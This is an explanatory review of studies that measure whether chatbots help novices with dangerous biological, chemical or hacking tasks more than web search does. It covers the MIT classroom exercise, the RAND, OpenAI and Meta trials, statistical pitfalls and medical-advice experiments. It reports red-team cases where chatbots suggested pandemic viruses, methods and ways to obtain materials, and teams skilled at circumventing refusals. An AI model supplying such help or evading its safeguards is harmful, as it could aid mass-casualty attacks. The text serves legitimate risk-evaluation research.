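# Language models and web search as sources of harmful technical information

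## What is compared, and how a fair comparison is made

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, including scientific papers and textbooks, so the chatbots can answer technical questions in most fields. Some of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. Virology, for example, helps people make vaccines, but it could also help someone start an epidemic. AI companies, governments and outside researchers have therefore tried to find out whether chatbots make it easier to cause serious harm.

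Much of the knowledge in an alarming chatbot answer was already on the open web, so the answer alone does not show how much the chatbot helps. Researchers instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a language model than without one, when they can still use a search engine. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as the gain over public tools alone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the comparison is with the internet because it is the alternative people can reach most easily. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, while the measured effect may be zero or negative.

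### A list of documents and a composed answer

A search engine returns documents, and the user has to guess the terms a specialist would use, open the pages, judge which ones to trust and assemble the information in the right order. A language model writes a single answer to the user's question, and the user can reply with a follow-up question, a complaint or a photograph. But the user can't see how the model judged and combined its information. A wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one, and some wrong details don't come from any document. A web page usually has an author and a date, and other search results may contradict it. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find, which reduces this difference, but the model still composes the answer.

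Public information can still be useless to a given person. It becomes actionable when it is specific, correct and complete enough for that person to act on, and much published science is not actionable for people outside the field. Papers use terms that a beginner would not know to search for, and they leave out what every trained reader knows. The missing information may be in another paper, about equipment the reader does not own. Some know-how, which researchers call tacit knowledge, comes only with practice and is hard to write down. Gupta and colleagues describe the concern that a language model may reduce the time, skill and judgment a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan.

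*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) adds that a model, besides combining many sources and explaining them at a beginner's level, can bring up things the user did not know to ask about. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed. One hypothesis is that they failed because of the cult's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology but apparently missed an elementary distinction between a microbe and the poison it makes. A search engine would not have corrected him unless he had searched for the distinction, and people do not look up what they think they already know. This argument is about what models could do, and the paper left open whether the models of mid-2023 taught dual-use subjects any better than search engines did.

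### Five things "more helpful" can mean

A tenant whose boiler keeps losing pressure is a harmless example. A chatbot might lead the tenant to the same repair in ten minutes instead of an hour, which is a gain in speed. It might also mention a second valve that the tenant had never heard of, which is a gain in coverage, the share of the necessary points that the answer includes. Accuracy is the share of those included points that are right. Fit to the user's situation means that the advice suits the tenant's boiler and tools. Troubleshooting is help after a failure, such as when the pressure drops again and the tenant describes what happened and asks what to change.

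A gain in one of these is weak evidence of a gain in another. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had beginners work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle real biological or chemical materials. Participants with chatbots made their first requests for materials sooner than participants with search alone, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. A model can also lower accuracy without the user noticing. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested beginners on computer-based biology, plausible but misleading answers often hindered people more than refusals did, because a misleading answer can make people more confident while leading them to waste effort.

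The five also differ in how worrying they are. A person with months to spare gains little from saving an afternoon. Help after a failure is harder to replace. Anthropic emphasizes this point, arguing that the web is "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and that a website cannot respond when an unfamiliar process goes wrong. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it sells a chatbot and has to justify restricting it. A trial can test the claim if it gives people time to fail and try again, which a two-hour written exercise does not.

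### Two claims from 2023

The public argument took shape in the summer of 2023, around a classroom exercise and a Senate hearing. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described the exercise, which took place in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people, with no relevant technical background in the life sciences, spent an hour trying to get chatbots to help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested how to obtain materials and outside services. They refused only occasionally. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

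No group spent the same hour with a search engine alone, so the exercise cannot show uplift. Each group also shared one computer for the chatbots while its members could search the web on their own devices, which mixed the two sources that a comparison has to separate. The evidence was what each group reported at the end. Soice and colleagues acknowledged these limits, calling their work a "qualitative classroom exercise". They also conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that the models had missed one essential requirement. They observed that the chatbots suggested the methods an expert would have picked. The answers were therefore good, but they were also in the published literature, where a determined searcher might have found them. The exercise did not measure how long that search would have taken.

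On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps towards biological harm require a high level of expertise and involve knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether models could supply this knowledge. They found that models at the time filled in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added protections. At the hearing he was more specific and told senators to aim at 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The written testimony gives the findings only at what Amodei called a very coarse level of detail, and it does not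 mention any group of people working with search alone.

These claims predict different results. Soice and colleagues were worried about public knowledge that a chatbot gathers and explains. If they were right, uplift should mostly be in speed and coverage, and a patient person with a search engine should be able to catch up. Amodei was worried about knowledge that people can't find by searching. If he was right, extra hours of searching would not close the gap, which should appear in accuracy on hard questions and in troubleshooting. Neither the exercise nor the testimony could show which prediction was correct, because that requires comparing similar groups of people with and without a model.

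### How a trial works

The standard method is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in results to the treatment. One group can use a language model and the web, while the internet-only group can use search engines and websites but no language model. If participants chose their own group, the technically confident might all choose the language model, and researchers could mistake the effect of their confidence for uplift.

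The trial by Hong and colleagues shows what a fair comparison takes in practice. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and 76 to work without them, using a procedure that outsiders can audit. The groups worked in separate rooms on laptops that the study provided. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group. A course for the model group alone could teach its members some biology and so inflate the difference between the groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) warns about this danger in its advice on such studies.

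Grading has to be blind, meaning that graders do not know which group produced the work. In the laboratory trial, two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed them across groups before anyone measured them. In Gupta and colleagues' study of written plans, subject experts scored the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of each stage without knowing whether the writer had used a model. Participants cannot be blinded in the same way, because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot.

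Researchers must then decide whether to leave on the model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harm. A trial with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user could get from the product today. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a result of this kind, that safeguards did little to hold beginners back. A null result in such a trial may only mean that the model refused. Removing the safeguards lets researchers estimate what the model could contribute if someone got past the protections or stole it. Anthropic removed them for its planning trials for that reason, and Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. A large effect found this way applies to a version of the model that the public cannot buy.

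A novice is a person with little or no training in the field tested, but the exact criteria also vary from trial to trial. Hong and colleagues admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Gupta and colleagues required slightly more background in most of their fields, at least one college course but no completed degree. They set no minimum for nuclear scenarios. Uplift found in one of these populations may not occur in the other.

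Trials also differ in when participants get the model. Gupta and colleagues tested separately whether a model helps people write a plan from scratch and whether it helps them improve an existing plan. For the from-scratch comparison, they compared people who had a model from the start with people who had only search. For the revision comparison, one group planned with search on the first day and revised with the model on the second, and the researchers compared each person's two scores. Because no group revised with search alone on the second day, the revision comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of more time and a fresh look.

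### What goes wrong

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, because published trials often leave out awkward details. The 16 studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies focused on worst-case misuse.

Much of the difficulty interviewees described involved the internet-only group. One remarked that the comparison group in a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, whereas everyone in an uplift trial has a chatbot at home. McCaslin and colleagues also describe the risk of participants using AI tools after hours, and note that bonuses for good results, which researchers pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, give participants a reason to cheat. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group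 admitted in an exit survey to occasional AI use. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, though the count depends on participants having answered honestly.

Search engines are now a source of contamination because they place AI-written summaries above their results. A participant who obeys every rule can still read a language model's answer. Hong and colleagues used firewalls on the devices and the network to block these summaries and the chatbot sites, but blocking cannot remove the AI-written text on ordinary web pages. Some evaluators try to avoid this problem by allowing "2023 level online resources", a phrase that McCaslin and colleagues quote from Anthropic, but the web of 2023 is not easy to recreate for a participant in 2026.

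Whether the web-search group should see AI summaries depends on what a study is trying to measure. Strictly blocking them gives a clean estimate of what language models add to the older web, but hardly anyone searches that way now, since most people see AI summaries whether they want them or not. Allowing the summaries would be more realistic and would shrink the measured difference. One expert described a "boiling frog" problem to Paskov and colleagues, in which each new model is compared with a group that has last year's AI, so every step looks small while the total grows large. A fixed comparison group without AI is therefore better for measuring how much chatbots have changed what a novice can do. To measure what one more model adds, the comparison group should have whatever people can already use, and company policies and laws often depend on this second measurement. A study should state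 which of the two it is making.

Other faults bias the result in a direction that a reader can sometimes work out. Unskilled users lower the measured uplift. One interviewee expected little from a complete newcomer to chatbots and more from the same person six months later. Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to get the best help a model can give, makes a capable model look weak. Participants' expectations may bias the result either way, since people who know they have a chatbot may try harder or trust it too much. The treatment can also change during the trial. One team found that the same named model refused more often after an update the team had not been told about. In the laboratory trial, newly released models became available to participants in the last weeks.

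Two limits have no technical fix. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they recruit students and hope that the difference in motive and persistence does not matter much. They also have to pick one of many routes to a goal. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. That seems right, because most of these faults are specific to a design.

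### Ratios and absolute rates

Trials commonly report a risk ratio, which is the success rate in the group with a model divided by the success rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 3 means people with a model succeeded three times as often. The ratio can mislead when it is reported without the two success rates.

Suppose a person must complete all five steps of a project. Two steps depend on information, such as choosing a method, and three are hands-on. Each step independently has a 50% chance of success, so the chance of completing the project is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If a language model raises the success rate of the two information steps to 90% and doesn't change the hands-on ones, the chance becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10.1%, which is a risk ratio of 3.24.

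Next make the hands-on work harder, so that each of those three steps succeeds only 10% of the time.

| Case | Each information step | Each hands-on step | Whole project | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier hands-on work, search only | 50% | 50% | 3.1% | |
| Easier hands-on work, with a model | 90% | 50% | 10.1% | 3.24 |
| Harder hands-on work, search only | 50% | 10% | 0.025% | |
| Harder hands-on work, with a model | 90% | 10% | 0.081% | 3.24 |

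The ratio is the same in both cases because the hands-on steps appear in both rates and cancel out. But for every ten thousand people who try, the model adds about 700 successes in the easier case and fewer than 6 in the harder one. "More than three times as likely" would be true of both. The table also implies that even perfect information could not raise the harder project's success rate above 0.1%, the chance of getting through its three hands-on steps.

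The absolute rate also misleads on its own. "Under 0.1% either way" sounds reassuring but hides the fact that the model more than tripled the danger. If ten thousand people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from between two and three to about eight, which matters a great deal when one success could kill thousands. The absolute rate in a trial also depends on artificial conditions, such as a laboratory stocked in advance. A ratio may carry over to the outside world somewhat better, but real steps are not independent. Able people tend to do well at all of them, and failed attempts teach something. If a model also helped with the hands-on work, the success rates for those steps would no longer cancel out of the ratio.

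Low rates also make ratios hard to measure. With 75 people in each group, the harder project would produce no successes at all in more than nine trials out of ten, leaving no ratio to report. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 with search alone (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, meaning a lower success rate with models, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62 and so included higher rates as well. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

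## The 2024 attack-planning exercises by RAND and OpenAI

In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, each published a study comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. The earlier classroom exercise at MIT had no internet-only group. In RAND's *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of researchers played terrorists and wrote plans for a biological attack. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), people working alone answered questions about how to make biological weapons. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between the two groups. These studies are the main source of the claim that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker broadly what the internet already provides.

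Both studies tested models from 2023, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The studies still matter because people continue to cite their finding and later researchers designed trials to address the weaknesses in these two.

### How RAND ran its exercise

RAND's main comparison had twelve teams of three people. Mouton and his co-authors wrote four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either model A or model B. The researchers assigned teams to these conditions at random. They did not name the models, so that nobody would take the results as a verdict on a particular product.

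Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. The members were not novices, though some knew little about past biological attacks. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone with experience of language models.

Eight experts scored the plans on a 9-point scale, on which 1 meant completely unworkable and 9 meant flawless. Four judged whether the biology would work, and four judged whether the operation would. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to debate the highest and lowest scores, and then gave their final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's two scores into a single viability score using the geometric mean (the square root of their product), because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan with 3 for biology and 3 for operations gets 3.0. A plan with 5 and 1 gets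 only 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3.

### RAND's scores

| Viability score (1 to 9) | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and the teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Together, the eight teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. None of these differences was statistically significant by the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

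With only four teams in each column, one unusual team can change an average a lot. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it got the lowest score in its column. Both teams with models scored higher, but that may be due more to the internet-only team than to the models.

A rough calculation from the published scores puts the eight teams with models between about 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better than the internet-only teams (95% confidence interval). For model A alone, the interval extends nearly two points in either direction. On RAND's scale, two points separate a plan with "multiple flaws" (a score of 4) from one with "only minor flaws" (a score of 6), so the data do not rule out a large benefit from model A. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their sample could detect a change of about one point, and that confirming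 a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large.

On the operational part of the score, teams with model A scored 0.88 points higher than internet-only teams (p = 0.14), but on the biological part they scored 0.50 points lower (p = 0.68). Teams with model B scored lower than internet-only teams on both. Mouton and colleagues say model A's operational advantage may have been due to chance, because the chat logs did not clearly show that the better ideas had come from the model. In scenario 3, the team with model A wrote a confused and partly wrong account of the biology, then put most of its effort into an operation based on those mistakes.

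The chat logs and interviews help explain why the models added so little. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to ordinary searching. One team said that model A "just saves time" and offered nothing that was missing from the published literature. Model B answered more readily, but its answers came in small pieces and needed checking, which one team thought might have cancelled out the benefit. Another team was pleased with model B and said they had got the information they needed, but their plan received the lowest score of the twelve. This is only one team, but its experience fits the worry that fluent answers can give people unwarranted confidence.

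### The team that scored highest

Two of the three teams RAND added to scenario 3 had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The team using model A scored 2.12 and the team using model B scored 1.25, both among the three lowest scores of all fifteen teams. Access to a chatbot had not made them competent planners. But no similar team worked with the internet alone, so it is impossible to tell from their scores whether the models helped a little, had no effect or made things worse.

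The third extra team joined because the original teams were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were very experienced with language models, including ways around refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. They used model B and scored 5.24, the highest of the fifteen scores. In the same scenario, the internet-only team scored 3.57 and the two original teams with models averaged 2.81.

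Mouton and colleagues examined the chat logs, spoke to the team and attributed the plan's biology mainly to careful reading of academic papers rather than to the model. They also found that the team had not relied on the model for the central tactics of its operation. They concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a language model.

The score should be discounted somewhat. The team started and finished later than the others, only four experts marked its plan, and the plan did not go through the two-day discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave 4.74, still higher than all but one of the original twelve. The conclusion about team make-up is plausible, since scores varied so much among teams with the same tools. But RAND did not run a second team with the same skills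 and no model, so its explanation for the high score depends on its own reading of the logs.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested far more people on much smaller tasks. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release.

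Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and its graders did not know who had used the model. As a sensible precaution, each task concerned a different organism or substance, so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon. The study was therefore five unconnected pieces of research, not the test of a single scenario that Walsh (2024) describes in a critique for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This meant it could not measure whether GPT-4 helped anyone combine the steps into a plan, which was the whole of RAND's exercise.

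Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The accuracy score measured whether an answer included all the key steps, so it mixed coverage with correctness. A separate completeness score, which measured whether the answer included the details needed to carry out those steps, was 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. OpenAI warned that the completeness gains might partly reflect writing habits, because language models produce long lists, while people don't always write down the details they find online.

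Participants took roughly 20 to 30 minutes per task with or without GPT-4. Those who had the model opened fewer web pages, so it replaced some of their searching, but they did not rate the tasks as any easier. Hardly anyone in either group proposed an original method.

### The dispute over significance

OpenAI described the accuracy gains as not statistically significant, but that depends on a correction for making many comparisons at once, and critics objected to the correction.

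OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on each measure and each task, separately for experts and students. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make up to 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 50 comparisons a result would count as significant only if its p-value were below 0.001.

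None of OpenAI's results were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the analysis in the footnote was correct, not the one in the main text. The correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear idea of what they are looking for. Marcus thought OpenAI should have run a single test of its one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI made a real effect look like noise by splitting the data into many small comparisons and then raising the threshold for significance on each. He also pointed out that a nonsignificant result does not prove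 there is no effect, especially with only 25 people in each group.

Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural measure to test. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had committed to that single test before it saw any data, because the correction guards against picking the most striking measure afterwards. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and make it easier to find. Marcus himself called for a larger study of experts with one test specified in advance.

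Two of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 25 people with GPT-4 did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If chance had put slightly better researchers in that group, they would tend to do better on every task. He also noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4, compared with 1 of 25 without it, a risk ratio of 4. If those five experts had been divided between the groups at random, at least four would have landed in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

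OpenAI had its own reservations about significance testing. Standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, but in a study meant to give early warning, missing a danger could do far more harm than raising a false alarm. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 without refusals "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". That is more concerning than "no difference", but it seems fair, because the best estimate from the data is a modest gain for experts, with a lot of uncertainty about its size.

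Statistics cannot establish how much such a gain would matter. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. Its threshold of 8 out of 10 was a judgment, and nobody has shown that a person who scores 8 is much closer to making a weapon than a person who scores 7.

### Refusals

In OpenAI's study, the students used the ordinary version of GPT-4, while the experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. OpenAI did not want to give students the research version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. OpenAI noticed that people with the ordinary version spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

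This makes the gap between 0.88 and 0.25 hard to interpret. Experts may have gained more because they asked better questions and could recognise a good answer, or students might have gained just as much from a model that did not refuse. The study cannot separate these explanations because the two groups differed in both their expertise and the model they used. OpenAI also found that its students were older and better educated than it had intended, and it declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

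Refusals are an even bigger problem for RAND's result. Both of RAND's models had their safeguards on, and the teams with model A said refusals were a main reason they went back to Google. The null result may therefore partly reflect refusals rather than gaps in the models' knowledge. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models without safeguards, which they say might have been less capable at the time, but they add that future ones could be both more capable and less restricted.

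OpenAI's experts had the largest accuracy gain in the study, and their results come closest to showing what a model of that period could contribute without safeguards. But their version of GPT-4 could not browse the web or run data-analysis tools, which OpenAI thought could have made it noticeably more useful.

### Hard plans and paper plans

RAND's task may have been too hard for anyone to do well. None of the fifteen plans reached 7, the lowest score that RAND called satisfactory. If a task is too hard for everyone, a tool that helps with part of it may barely change the final score. Mouton and colleagues say that the participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, that the design may have held them back, or that planning such an attack may be very difficult. Either of the first two problems could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

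Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though. Scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24, so a model had room to raise a team's score, and one team with no training in biology did much better than the rest. The coarseness of the scoring may have mattered more. Walsh points out that two plans can both be unlikely to succeed for different reasons, and a single number doesn't show whether a model fixed one of the problems. OpenAI's marking had a similar weakness. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, so they could score about the same as someone who had found nothing useful. OpenAI defended this rule by arguing that failing at a basic step would make the later ones impossible. The rule makes sense for judging whether an attack would work, but it makes partial help harder to detect. Mouton and colleagues suggested dividing the scores into finer categories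 in future exercises.

A more basic limitation is that no participant had to carry out a plan. An attack requires a good plan, but the attacker must also obtain materials, do the laboratory work and notice when something has gone wrong. Both studies acknowledge this. The RAND researchers expected carrying out a plan to be harder than writing one, and noted that only 36 of the more than 200,000 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years used a biological weapon.

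OpenAI's researchers saw from their participants' searches that detailed methods and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than they had expected, even for quite dangerous organisms. Since biological attacks have remained rare anyway, OpenAI suggested that the real obstacle is more likely to be access to a laboratory or the expertise to work in one. If so, a chatbot that repeats published methods would help attackers little, but one that could replace some of the missing expertise would help them much more. Neither study was designed to detect help with expertise.

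The results are also compatible with Amodei's warning to the Senate, which was about models two to three years in the future. They count against the more immediate warning from Soice and colleagues, whose participants spent only an hour with chatbots. RAND's teams had up to 80 hours per person, and the answers that looked alarming in the logs generally matched what was already online. Mouton and colleagues call these answers "unfortunate" rather than harmful because they found none that gave a team a meaningful advantage over searching.

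### Meta's tests of Llama 3

Meta ran its own comparisons before releasing Llama 3 in July 2024. Anyone can download the Llama 3 models, so Meta could not rely on controlling how people used them afterwards.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a smaller exercise similar to RAND's, in which teams of two had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. Teams used either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. The model could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance, whereas GPT-4 had no tools in OpenAI's exercise. Experts scored each plan on four stages of an attack, for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success.

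Meta reported no significant uplift overall or in separate analyses of the chemical scenarios, the biological scenarios and the two model sizes it tested. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing such attacks. Meta says a preliminary study confirmed that the sample was large enough, but the paper does not give the number of teams or their scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the teams with Llama 3 did slightly better, slightly worse or the same, or how large an effect the exercise could have missed. The result agrees with RAND's but adds little evidence for it.

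*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about a hacking test that Meta ran with 62 volunteers from its staff. Half were experts in offensive security, who break into systems to test them. The other half had technical backgrounds but were novices at hacking. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated break-in with access to only the internet, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with access to Llama 3 as well. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

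With Llama 3, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer and were less than two minutes faster on each. Neither difference in completed phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour. Novices said that the model reduced their mental effort. The experts' comments were mixed, and one said that the AI was "as bad as I am" at the challenges.

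Because everyone did the hour without the model first, practice could account for some of the novices' improvement. Starting half the volunteers with the model would have let the researchers separate its effect from that of practice. Other faults may have reduced the measured improvement. Some participants were short of time in the second hour because the session ran into their meetings, and some let the model finish long answers they would normally have interrupted, to give observers a full record. Wan and colleagues list these problems and conclude that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". That conclusion is fair for Llama 3 in one-hour exercises, but the test could only have detected a large effect.

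### How "no significant difference" became "no added risk"

According to Walsh, RAND said in its press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group, which is a stronger claim than its report supports. In the report, Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Walsh also thought that OpenAI overstated its result by referring to the creation of biological threats in its headline, when the study had measured only access to information.

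The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government advisory body, took a similar position in January 2024. It said that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they provided no information that wasn't already on the internet. That reasoning leaves out the possibility that people do better with the same information when a model finds and explains it for them, as the experts in OpenAI's exercise may have done.

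At the end of 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues quoted the Commission's statement in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the evidence. They concluded that the language models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and conducting an attack, compared with internet access. Their review lists only three studies that made this comparison: RAND's, OpenAI's and a brief account by Anthropic of its Claude 3 model. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without giving enough detail to judge its significance. Peppin and colleagues also observed that Gryphon Scientific had taken part in most of the studies they reviewed. Gryphon wrote and marked OpenAI's tasks and employed two of RAND's eight judges, so the agreement between the two main studies is somewhat less independent than it looks.

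Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence of 2024 did not support the most alarming claims about the models of the time. But it was also too limited to show that those models were harmless, and it could not be used to judge later ones. RAND later published the opposite conclusion about newer models, in a paper by different authors. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments had created a false sense of security by relying on inadequate tests and assuming that amateurs would fail for lack of tacit knowledge.

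## Speed and coverage on harmless questions

An attack plan's score does not show whether a chatbot found the facts faster than a search engine would have, or whether it added facts that a searcher would have missed. Trials on harmful tasks seldom measure speed and coverage directly. OpenAI timed its participants and found little difference, but some spent part of that time trying to get around refusals. Experiments that compare chatbots with search engines on everyday questions, such as those about medical symptoms, shopping and gardening, avoid that problem. In these experiments, chatbots often made people faster but seldom made them more accurate, and people rarely noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

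### Medical symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to respond to medical scenarios as if they had come up at home, by choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

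The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a comparison group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of that group relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. Access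 to a chatbot had therefore reduced people's coverage of relevant conditions.

The conversations show where the information was lost.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

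The drop between the first two rows came partly from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the models correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

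The second drop happened after the model had given a correct suggestion. On average, a conversation contained 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. One participant said they made a choice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

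Tests of models alone can overstate how much a model helps a novice. A model's score on expert questions measures the knowledge it can supply to someone who asks well and recognises the right answer, and a novice may do neither. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also found that novices with models did worse than the models alone. Simulating the users with software does not solve the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a second model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and it did well on different scenarios than they did.

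The result may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. The scenarios involved common conditions, so the comparison group could draw on their own experience. Few people have such experience of specialist chemistry or virology. A novice in those fields would get less from a search engine, but would also find it harder to describe the problem to a chatbot and judge its suggestions. The study also used models from August to October 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would produce better results for users.

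### Choosing a car

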